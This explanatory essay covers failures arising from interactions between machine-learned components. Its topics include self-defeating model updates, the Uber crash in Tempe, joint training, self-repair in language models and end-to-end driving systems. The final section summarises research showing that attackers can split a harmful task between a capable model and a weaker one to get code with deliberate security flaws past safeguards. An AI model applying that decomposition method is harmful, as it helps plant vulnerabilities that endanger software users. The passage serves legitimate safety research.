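Retraining the third model can't solve this. On another road the true distances are 3 and 4.5 metres, and both networks estimate them correctly. The third model receives the same two numbers on both roads, but the right answers differ, so no version of it can always be right, as it could before the improvement. Wu and colleagues call the added error *upstream compatibility error*, because the best version of one upstream model depends on the errors of the other.

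In this example, engineers could still trace the failure to one network, because the right network reports 4.5 metres when the true distance is 5.5. If the carmaker had required accuracy within half a metre every time, the right network would have violated its specification, and fixing it too would restore the system. But if the carmaker had required only an average error below half a metre, both networks could meet the requirement before and after the change.

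Improving a model can also do harm by making it too similar to another model. In a second illustration by Wu and colleagues, the new version of one upstream model is more accurate than the old one but always gives the same answer as the other upstream model. The downstream model therefore loses the extra information that came from their differences. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could happen in online advertising, where one model predicts whether someone will click on an advert and another predicts whether they will buy the product. The two predictions are closely related because nobody can buy through the advert without clicking first.

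### An experiment with driving data

Wu and colleagues also looked for self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians, using KITTI, a public collection of driving images. The system uses two cameras side by side. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the size of this shift, in pixels, is its *disparity*. Nearby objects have large disparities and distant ones have small disparities:

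distance = C / disparity

where C is a constant that depends on the cameras. If C is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. Reporting the disparity one pixel too low adds about 26 centimetres to the distance of the near object but about 7 metres to that of the far one.

A neural network estimates the disparity at each pixel, and an ordinary program converts these estimates into 3D points. One model then detects cars from the points and the images, and another detects pedestrians.

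The researchers compared two versions of the disparity network, an old one trained to minimize errors in distance and a new one trained to minimize errors in disparity. The average error in disparity was 1.28 for the old version and 1.21 for the new one. The researchers then retrained the car and pedestrian detectors on each version's output, using two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The last column gives the scores when the researchers supplied the true disparities.

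| Detector | Old network | New network | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection got worse with both designs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to upstream error. A small disparity error matters much more for distant objects, so training the old network on distance had made it especially accurate far away. The new network reduced the disparity error within 20 metres from 1.32 to about 1.2, but beyond that, where most of the cars were, the error rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2.

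For pedestrians, Point-RCNN's score fell by almost seven points, while Frustum PointNet's hardly changed. On a second measure, which compares positions as seen from above, both scores fell, with Frustum PointNet's dropping from 50.49 to 48.29.

These losses need a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new network was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included pedestrians at all distances. The new network's output was noisier for the distant ones, which could have made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. To test this, they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only. Switching to the new disparity network now raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. The new network was better for this task, but the detectors could not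 benefit from it when they were trained on pedestrians at all distances.

Whether the new network was an improvement depends on the test. If the researchers had compared the two versions by their error in metres, the old one would probably have scored better, since they trained it to minimise that error. This could explain the losses in car detection, and it suggests that engineers should choose an upstream model's test with the downstream tasks in mind. But no single average suits both detectors, because the car detector needs accuracy far away and the pedestrian detector needs it nearby. A better test also wouldn't explain the pedestrian losses, because the new network was more accurate at the short distances that matter for pedestrians.

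A more serious weakness is that Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so a change of about one point in car detection could be partly luck. The loss of almost seven points is harder to attribute to luck. Reassuringly, every detector did far better with the true disparities, so perfect upstream information would have helped a great deal even though a small improvement did not.

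### How often updates do harm

None of these papers measures how often updating a model damages the systems that depend on it. Sculley and colleagues describe patterns they consider common or dangerous, but don't count them. Nushi and colleagues studied one system, and their manual corrections were more accurate than a real update would be. Wu and colleagues used one upstream change to show that improving a model can make a system worse, and they acknowledge that upstream improvements often help downstream models too.

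To estimate the rate, researchers would need a large sample of real updates, chosen without regard to their effects, and the scores of every dependent model before and after each one. They would also have to distinguish lower scores from harm, because a strange caption may be harmless and a car's object detector can lose a point of average precision without causing a collision.

The experiments are also old, and Kästner and colleagues point out that some entrants in the same captioning competition used a single model for the whole task instead of dividing it among several. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The reasoning about cancelling errors doesn't depend on the experiments' age, since it applies to any model that has to decide from the imperfect outputs of two others.

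Engineers can catch many harmful updates by retesting the downstream models before release. Wu and colleagues noticed the lower scores because they ran those tests. The danger is greater when another team uses a model without its makers' knowledge, because nobody will think to test that team's models. An average over all the data can also hide a problem, so Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring separate slices of the data.

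They also suggest that a team keep using a frozen copy of an upstream model until it has checked the new version. This prevents surprises, but the copy becomes outdated, and the team may have to maintain several versions at once. Wu and colleagues propose constraining a model's outputs, for instance by calibrating its probabilities, so that a new version's outputs are more like those the downstream models received before. Joint training can sometimes help, though they note that downstream tasks may have conflicting aims.

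### The crash in Tempe

These experiments measured scores, but a fatal crash in 2018 shows more closely how parts of a real driving system affected one another. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Two months later, Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported a preliminary finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that all aspects of the self-driving system had been operating normally, with no fault messages.

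According to the NTSB's final report, radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her soon afterwards. The software then kept changing its label for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
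| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its label and previous positions. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it kept discarding the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. The label "other" had no expected direction, so the software predicted that an object with that label would stay where it was.

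The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at about 72 kilometres per hour. Within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking, it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres. But the software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it could no longer avoid a collision within those limits.

The software then delayed emergency braking for one second. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless, violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. If the car still couldn't avoid a collision after that second, Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow down gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 kilometres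 per hour.

### Whether any part was incorrect

The software that labelled objects was wrong in an ordinary sense, because it never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian and a person looking at the scene would have known she was one. But the engineers expected a system under development to mislabel some objects, so whether this was a failure depends on how many errors, and of what kind, the rest of the software had to tolerate.

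The path prediction followed its design. Its rule of discarding old positions when a label changed would do little harm if labels rarely changed, but they changed repeatedly, and each time the rule discarded information about movement. Neither an accuracy score for the labels nor a test of path prediction with stable labels would necessarily have revealed this mismatch.

The changing labels were only part of the problem. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" persisted, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane, which was also wrong. The NTSB found that the design didn't allow for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a path from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. The hazard was already known, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, the operators occasionally met people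 crossing this way, and their training covered it.

A contributor to a system safety mailing list argues in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* that a proper search for hazards would have exposed the unsuitable categories. On this view, the fault lay in the requirements, which would make the crash resemble Leveson's chemical reactor, where the computer also did what its designers had asked. But no part gave a wrong answer at the reactor, while in Tempe the labels were wrong for more than five seconds.

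The braking software also did what Uber had designed it to do. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system that raises false alarms, but it criticised combining that delay with a decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. Both choices left the car relying on its operator, who had spent much of the drive looking down while her phone streamed a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

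The car had been set up so that Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for prioritising commands if both systems sent them. Each system could have worked properly alone and still have interfered with the other, as call forwarding and call waiting can. Switching off Volvo's system prevented this conflict but removed a backup. In a simulation by Volvo that assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

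The crash is evidence that people can't judge a learned component's errors without considering the parts that receive its output. It is not a clean example of an interaction failure, since the labels were wrong and the operator was not watching the road. The absence of fault messages meant only that the system had not detected a fault in itself. A change in a classifier's output triggers no alarm unless engineers have defined such changes as faults.

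After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. It also moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber told the NTSB that a later version of its software, run on the recorded sensor data, labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included all the software changes above and others, so we can't tell from this result which of them would have been enough to save her.

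## Whether training the parts together removes interaction failures

If the carmaker trained the pedestrian and braking networks together, an error such as reporting every distance two metres too short would do no harm. The general argument for joint training is that the same holds for every mismatch that spoils the final result, because training optimises the interactions between the parts as well as the parts themselves. No part then has to be correct alone, so it doesn't matter that nobody can write its specification.

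Joint training is a good answer to some of the problems with separately trained models. The self-defeating improvements that Wu and colleagues found depend on engineers judging an upstream model by its own test, and pure joint training has no such test. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) mostly criticizes the method but credits it with directing every learning step at the final goal.

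Engineers who train the parts together don't have to specify what each part should do, but they still have to specify in the loss what the whole system should do. Even if engineers had trained every part of the controller at Leveson's chemical reactor together, the reactor would still have overheated if the loss had rewarded freezing the controls after any alarm. Joint training also can't adjust a part that engineers leave out of it. Volvo's emergency braking was not part of Uber's software, so Uber could not have trained the two to share the brakes without Volvo's help.

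### How the error signal reaches every part

Two parts with one weight each are enough to show how joint training works. Part A multiplies its input x by a weight w, and part B multiplies A's output by a weight v. The final output is v × w × x, and engineers want it to equal y. With the squared error as the loss, a small increase in either weight changes the loss at these rates:

for v: 2(vwx − y) × wx

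for w: 2(vwx − y) × v × x

These rates are called *gradients*. A computer calculates them backwards from the output, which is why the method is called *backpropagation*. Both gradients are calculated from the same final error. To get the gradient for A, the computer multiplies that error by v, which is how much B's output changes when A's output changes.

Let x and y both be 1, and let w start at 0.5 and v at 1. The output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The gradients are −0.5 for v and −1 for w, so increasing either weight lowers the loss. If each weight increases by a tenth of the size of its gradient, v becomes 1.05 and w becomes 0.6, which raises the output to 0.63 and lowers the loss to about 0.14. Both parts have improved, although engineers compared only the final output with a target.

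Repeating the step brings the loss down to zero, which happens whenever v × w = 1. Part A can output the true value and B can leave it unchanged, or A can output half the value and B can double it. The loss is the same in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor an A that is correct by itself.

The gradient for A also depends on the current state of B. If v is 0, A's gradient is 0 and its weight doesn't change. If v is negative, A's weight moves in the opposite direction from the one it would take if v were positive. Backpropagation works only if small changes in a part's output lead to small, calculable changes in the final result. An ordinary program that turns a score into yes or no usually blocks the gradient, because a slightly different score leaves the answer unchanged.

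Wu and colleagues list more practical reasons why large companies often can't train everything together. A cloud provider may own one of the models and not allow changes to it. Two models may run on incompatible software, or their training data may be in different data centres. A company may want to update a model of its users' preferences every few hours, but can't retrain a large language model that often. An upstream model may also serve thousands of others, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one's errors.

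### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Some theoretical support for the absorption argument comes from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns a *policy*, a rule that selects an action in each situation, by copying an expert. Suppose the program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane. A small error moves the car towards the edge. The recordings contain no examples from there, so another error becomes more likely, and the car drifts further.

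Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Their result concerns a task with T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert meets, and let J be the expected total cost. Then:

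J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The probability of making at least one mistake is at most about Tε. In the worst case, the first mistake makes every later step go wrong, which adds a loss of up to T.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a different limit for a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations that it causes itself:

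J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and u equal to 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1, compared with at most 10 for the policy trained only on the expert's situations.

These are upper limits, and a real policy may do much better, but errors on the scale of the larger limit are possible. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The formula for its expected mistakes fits a program that should keep repeating one of two symbols and does so by copying the last one it wrote. One slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip reverses it. At an error rate of 0.001 per step, the program gets about 4.7 of 100 symbols wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if it is given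 the correct previous symbol each time.

The smaller limit depends on u, which is low if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u may be close to T, and the two limits are almost the same. The comparison also assumes the same ε in both cases, but a poor driver may get into harder situations than a good one.

To train a policy on the situations it causes, Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger:

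1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat from step 2.

In DAgger, the expert supplies the right action for situations that a good driver would never have reached, such as being at the edge of the lane. In the reported experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.*

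The theory supports only part of the case for joint training. According to the theory, engineers should train a component on the inputs it will receive in use. They can do this when training components separately, for example by training the traffic light colour model on the pictures that the locating model produces. Joint training does it automatically, since each part receives the other parts' current output. But joint training doesn't ensure that the system as a whole is trained on the inputs it will receive in use. If a carmaker trains a whole driving system on recordings of good drivers, the system's own steering still leads to situations that aren't in the recordings, however well its parts fit together.

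### Two parts that are right only together

The absorption argument also has a limit unrelated to long sequences. Suppose engineers want a pair of parts to return any input number unchanged, and they train the pair on numbers between 0 and 1. Part A learns to square its input, and part B learns to take the square root. Every training input comes back unchanged, so the loss is exactly zero. The table compares this pair with two alternatives.

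| Input | A squares, B takes the root | "Corrected" A passes the number on, B takes the root | Both pass the number on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.71 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | no real answer | −0.5 |

The trained pair turns −0.5 into 0.5 because squaring removes the minus sign and B can't restore it. If someone inspected A alone and corrected it to pass the number on unchanged, while B stayed the same, the pair would fail on almost all the inputs it used to handle properly.

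It is hard to say which part was at fault. A lost the sign, but this was harmless on every training input, and nobody had required A to preserve the sign. B computed the root of the number it received. The pair in the last column has the same training loss, so this is also a case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues studied, in a two-part system.

If the engineers add negative numbers to the training data, the loss is no longer zero, and joint training can make the parts fit by changing both. Retraining B alone could not make them fit. The example therefore supports joint training for inputs that are in the data. However, the less often a mismatch occurs in the data, the more weakly training corrects it. If −0.5 makes up one in 10,000 training inputs, its squared error of 1 adds only 0.0001 to the average loss, and training may leave the error in place if that slightly improves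 results on other inputs. This dependence on the training data is a serious weakness for preventing accidents, because engineers are most likely to leave out the combinations that nobody anticipates.

The Tempe crash illustrates both possibilities. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. If Uber had trained labelling and path prediction together on recordings of people crossing away from a crosswalk, the poor predictions would have raised the loss, and training might have removed the mismatch. Uber's cars had encountered such people, so the recordings could have existed. But with few or no such recordings, joint training would not have revealed that the two parts didn't fit.

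### When joint training fails to learn

Joint training can also fail to find a good solution that exists, because each part's gradient depends on the others. Glasmachers tested this with a chain of identical modules. Each module received one of ten symbols, passed it through a layer of four nodes and had to output the same symbol. A single module, with 94 weights, learned the task easily. Each additional module increased training time roughly tenfold. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations.

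Glasmachers then attached such modules to a network that recognises handwritten digits. On its own, the network was correct about 99.3 per cent of the time, and the extra modules only had to pass its answer along. With two modules, three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits. With three, only one run did, and with four, learning failed completely. He explains that the training signal for the first layers passes through all the later weights, which start at random values. Until some part works reasonably well, no part gets a useful signal about how to improve.

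In his last experiment, a robot on a small grid had to choose five moves in advance to reach a goal. One module learned to predict what each move would do, and another learned to choose moves using those predictions. The second module needed good predictions, but the first could learn to make them only if the robot explored the right parts of the grid. When trained together, the modules succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. Yet each module learned its job easily when the other already worked.

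Glasmachers calls his examples contrived and leaves open whether such limits will affect real tasks. The chain is especially hard to train because its four-node layers use a function whose slope is never more than a quarter, so the training signal can shrink quickly as it passes back through them. Larger networks with better designs do train successfully. The failures in his examples are also easy to notice, because a system that has learned nothing scores badly. They are a reason to doubt that joint training always works, but not evidence that it leaves hidden flaws in systems that score well.

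He recommends training simple modules first. Separate training can sometimes reach the same result as joint training if engineers choose each part's target well. *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels* (2020) describes a two-module network whose first module, trained on a substitute target, computed the same function on the training data as it did in joint training. The dataset was small and artificial, and finding a suitable target is the hard part in practice.

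### Layers that depend on each other

When joint training succeeds, the parts may fit each other so closely that engineers can't replace one of them. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found this among the layers of a single network:

1. They trained an eight-layer network to recognise 500 kinds of object in photographs. It was right 62.5 per cent of the time.
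2. They kept the first few layers with their weights fixed and gave the remaining layers new random weights.
3. They trained the new layers on the same photographs as before.

When Yosinski and colleagues kept only the first one or two layers of a trained network fixed and trained new later layers, the rebuilt network did as well as the original. When they kept between three and six, it did worse, with the largest losses at four and five. The original later layers had worked well with the fixed ones, but training the later layers alone did not find an equally good set. They call this *fragile co-adaptation*, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other in a way that training could find only by changing them together.

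When the researchers let all the layers train again, the loss of accuracy disappeared. This is evidence that joint training makes parts fit together, but also that it entangles them. The braking network that had adapted to distances two metres too short could be retrained after the pedestrian network was corrected, but in the co-adapted network, retraining one side did not fully restore accuracy. A carmaker with a system like this can't safely buy a new first half from a supplier and retrain only the second half.

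The experiment used one network design from more than a decade ago. Each data point took nine and a half days of computing, so there were few repetitions. The layers also had no separate tasks. Modules with clear tasks and their own training targets might depend on each other less.

### Repair inside language models

A more encouraging result comes from language models, whose layers also train together. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with seven billion weights unfinished sentences that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Each layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates a score for every possible next word. The researchers disabled one *attention layer*, which brings in information from earlier words, by replacing its output with its output for a different sentence.

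The researchers expected that disabling a layer would lower the score of the model's preferred answer by at least as much as the layer had contributed. The score usually fell by less, because a later attention layer contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Nobody had designed this backup, and the developers hadn't even used *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that the rest learn to work without them.

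McGrath and colleagues also describe the layers as relatively loosely coupled, because disabling one changed the contributions of only a few later layers. If this held for jointly trained systems in general, their parts would tolerate at least some of each other's failures.

Later work found that the repair was usually incomplete on ordinary text and varied greatly from one word to the next. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single *attention heads*, the smaller units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models and measured how much of each head's contribution the rest of the model replaced. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. Sometimes the model overcorrected and gave the right word a higher score without the head.

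Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than a learned backup. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Disabling a head often makes the total smaller, so the division makes the remaining contributions count for more. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the repair to this step. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a different mechanism in a task where the model must supply the right person's name. Two heads that normally lower a name's score when earlier heads have copied it explained 39 per cent of the repair, because they lowered it less when the earlier heads were disabled.

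These experiments disable a part while the model reads fairly ordinary text, so they don't show that the model would cope with a combination of inputs that was missing from its training. Repair can also hide a problem. An engineer who disables a head and notices little change may conclude that the head doesn't matter, when another part was making up for its loss. If that other part fails on some rare input, it will expose a flaw that had been latent, as the lander's stored touchdown signal was.

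### A driving system trained for its final plan

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, the best-known attempt to train a whole driving system jointly, with every earlier stage designed to serve the final plan. Its modules track other road users, map the road, forecast how each road user will move, predict which areas will be occupied and plan the car's path. The modules mostly pass each other lists of numbers called *queries* instead of finished descriptions such as a box around each car. A query can carry information that a box would leave out, so an early mistake may do less damage.

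Hu and colleagues tested different combinations of modules on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and how often a car following the planned path would have hit something.

| What the researchers trained | Distance from the driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
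| Planning, tracking, mapping and movement forecasts | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five tasks, connected as in UniAD | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All five tasks, as separate outputs of a shared network | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

The full system did best, which supports the idea of organising the parts around the final goal. But the tasks were trained together in all four versions, so the table doesn't compare joint training with separate training. It also counts against the purest form of the absorption argument, because the version trained only on the plan had more collisions than the full system, whose other modules were also trained on their own targets. Hu and colleagues also trained tracking and mapping first, rather than everything at once, because this was more stable, much as Glasmachers recommends.

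Some of UniAD's modules did worse at their own tasks than other systems. A specialised tracking system scored 0.378 on the main tracking measure, compared with UniAD's 0.359, and another system was better at finding lane dividers and crossings. Hu and colleagues accept this because their priority is planning. They also mention a case in which the planned path remained reasonable although the tracking module had missed objects. This would be an example of absorption if the later modules had made up for the missing information.

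In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) give a reason for caution about results on the nuScenes data. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of the data, so its current speed and direction are often enough to predict its path. They trained a simple network that received the car's own motion and a driving command but no camera images. Its planned paths hit something 0.37 per cent of the time, the same rate as a version of UniAD whose planner also received the car's motion.

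Li and colleagues then disturbed the camera images of VAD, another jointly trained driving system. Simulated rain cut its road-mapping score from 47.0 to 13.0, but the collision rate went from 0.33 to 0.29 per cent. Even completely blank images, which made the perception module useless, hardly affected the plan, because it barely depended on perception. But changing the reported speed changed the plan greatly, and a false reading of 100 metres per second produced absurd paths. Li and colleagues did not run this test on UniAD, but a reasonable plan after a missed object does not by itself establish that the parts compensated for one another.

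The usual scores also left out an important danger, that a planned path might cross the edge of the road. Li and colleagues found that this happened 2.93 per cent of the time with the network without cameras and 1.59 per cent with UniAD, so UniAD's perception was useful in a way the scores had missed. Engineers who trained or selected a system by those scores alone would have had little reason to prevent such crossings.

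All these results come from *open-loop* tests, in which the system's plan doesn't affect where the recorded car goes next. In a *closed-loop* test, the system controls a real or simulated car, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had been validated only in open-loop tests. UniAD's low collision rate, like the ε that Ross and Bagnell measure in the expert's situations, therefore doesn't show whether small errors would compound over a drive.

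### Checks between the stages

In a system of separate stages, engineers can inspect what one stage passes to the next. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) object that joint training removes this opportunity. Their example is machine translation. Older systems worked in steps, for instance labelling each word as a noun or verb, replacing it with a foreign word and then adding the right ending. Each step needed sanity checks, which could flag a problem before it spread. Newer systems use one network for the whole job, so they have no separate steps to check.

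Separate stages don't provide checks automatically. In the photo-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied, the detector output "blender" by mistake, and no check stopped it. Engineers could have added one, because a person can compare the word with the photograph. If the detector had instead output a list of numbers that only the next module could use, they would first have had to work out what the numbers represented. Glasmachers makes the related point that nothing in joint training forces a module to take on the role its designers intended.

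Designers can reply that joint training doesn't have to hide the intermediate results. They can give each module a target of its own and add its error to the loss:

total loss = planning loss + a × tracking loss + b × mapping loss + …

The constants a and b determine how much each target counts. UniAD uses this approach, so engineers can inspect its detected objects, map and forecasts as well as its final plan. The extra targets also provide a partial standard for judging each module.

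UniAD uses one of these readable outputs to check its planned path. After the planner proposes a path, an ordinary calculation moves it away from areas that another module predicts will be occupied. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, adding this step cut the collision rate from 0.30 to 0.13 per cent over the first second and from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent at three seconds. The paths moved slightly further from those of the human drivers, which seems a reasonable trade-off. Engineers wrote this step by hand, so they know what it is meant to do, but it still depends on a learned prediction of where other road users will be.

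The next module may not use the output that people can read. When VAD was given blank images, its map was useless but its plan looked almost normal, so checking the map would have revealed a failure that didn't show in the planning scores. But the same result means that a good map isn't evidence that the planner relies on it. To test whether it does, engineers have to change the map or the images and measure the effect on the plan, as Li and colleagues did with the images.

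Intermediate results also help investigators explain accidents. The NTSB could reconstruct, second by second, how Uber's software labelled Elaine Herzberg and predicted her path, because labelling and prediction were separate steps with recorded outputs. Uber could then change the rule that discarded her earlier positions. If a single network had turned the sensor data directly into braking commands, investigators would have found it much harder to learn why the car braked too late, and Uber would have had no single rule to change.

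### How driving systems mix the two approaches

Few designs train their parts entirely separately or entirely together. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most companies used a separate model for each driving task, which makes it easier to divide the work among teams. They also named products from Mobileye, Tesla and Nvidia in which several tasks shared part of a network but had separate outputs. Sharing saves computing power in the car, but training for one task can make performance on another worse.

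*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes UniAD as a turning point, after which researchers designed the tasks that come before planning to support it. Researchers still disagree about how to connect the modules for these tasks. *PARA-Drive* (2024) reports that designs with the modules in sequence, in parallel or in a mix of the two can all reach the best planning scores. Some modules that added nothing in sequence were useful in parallel. So a module's value depends on how engineers connect it to the others, even when they train all the modules together.

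Joint training passes the error signal from the planner back to perception, but while the car is driving, most designs still pass information only from perception to the planner, according to *MOJITO* (2026). The planner therefore can't direct perception to examine something by the roadside more closely. *MOJITO* proposes a single model that handles both perception and planning, so that each can influence the other.

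The direct evidence that unifying the parts helps is recent and mixed. *The Role of World Models in Shaping Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of systems that learn to predict how a traffic scene will develop, concludes that unified designs have not yet shown a significant advantage over traditional ones. *UniTeD* (2026) compares separate and unified versions of perception and planning that use the same type of planner. The unified version scored 2.8 points higher on PDMS, a combined measure of driving quality. The researchers attribute the gain to losing less information between the parts and accumulating fewer errors.

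This comparison addresses the question more directly than UniAD's because one version kept perception and planning separate. The average gain of 2.8 points suggests that joint learning removed some mismatches that occur in the test data. It could still have left others, like the one in the square-root example, that would lower the score only if the test included inputs that expose them.

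## Systems built from whole trained models

Even when engineers train all the parts of a system together, they later connect the system to things that weren't included in the training. A driving model shares the road with other cars and may ask staff for help. A language model may use a search engine, run programs or exchange messages with another company's model. Developers call a language model an *agent* when it takes a series of such actions to reach a goal. The jointly trained model then becomes a component of a larger system, and its training can't have corrected for mismatches with things it had never been connected to.

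Developers usually test a model on its own before release and call it safe if it passes. This treats safety as something a model has or lacks, wherever people use it.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject that assumption. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that persuades people to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be ordinary, such as a reminder of an urgent deadline. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives. They argue that the only way to make the model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

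If a marketer and a fraudster send identical requests, a model that receives only the request cannot tell them apart, so training cannot make it meet a specification that requires helping the marketer and refusing the fraudster. The pedestrian network likewise could not distinguish two street scenes that produce the same image.

Leveson made a similar point about the safety of valves. But Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is unacceptable however it is used, so a developer can judge the output without knowing the context. They first included intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented.

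Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and training individual models is not useless.

The best reason to test models individually is practical, since developers may build thousands of systems on one model, and removing a defect before release removes it from all of them. Nobody could test all those systems, because many don't exist when the model is released. A bad result is also more informative than a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an investigation in which most models often gave wrong answers to questions about an election. A model like that will mislead people in almost any product that passes on its answers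 unchecked.

A developer can therefore show whether a model meets a specification that covers only its inputs and outputs. To claim that the model will do no harm, the developer also has to describe what people will connect it to.

### Combining models that each pass a test

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether someone could get harmful results by combining two models that rarely produce them alone. Some harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly harmful. A weaker model with fewer safeguards can't manage the difficult part, but it will attempt the easy part, which a capable model would refuse. The researchers gave the difficult part to a capable model and the easy part to a weaker one, so they didn't have to get round the capable model's safeguards.

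In one experiment, researchers tried to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. They used 300 cases, made from 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, and paired three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 with five weaker models. They also had each model do the whole task alone, both in one step and in divided steps, to check that combining models mattered and not just dividing the task. Another language model, GPT-4, judged the results. The table gives the success rates with Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the three versions, which never succeeded alone.

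| Weaker model | Alone, one step | Alone, divided steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
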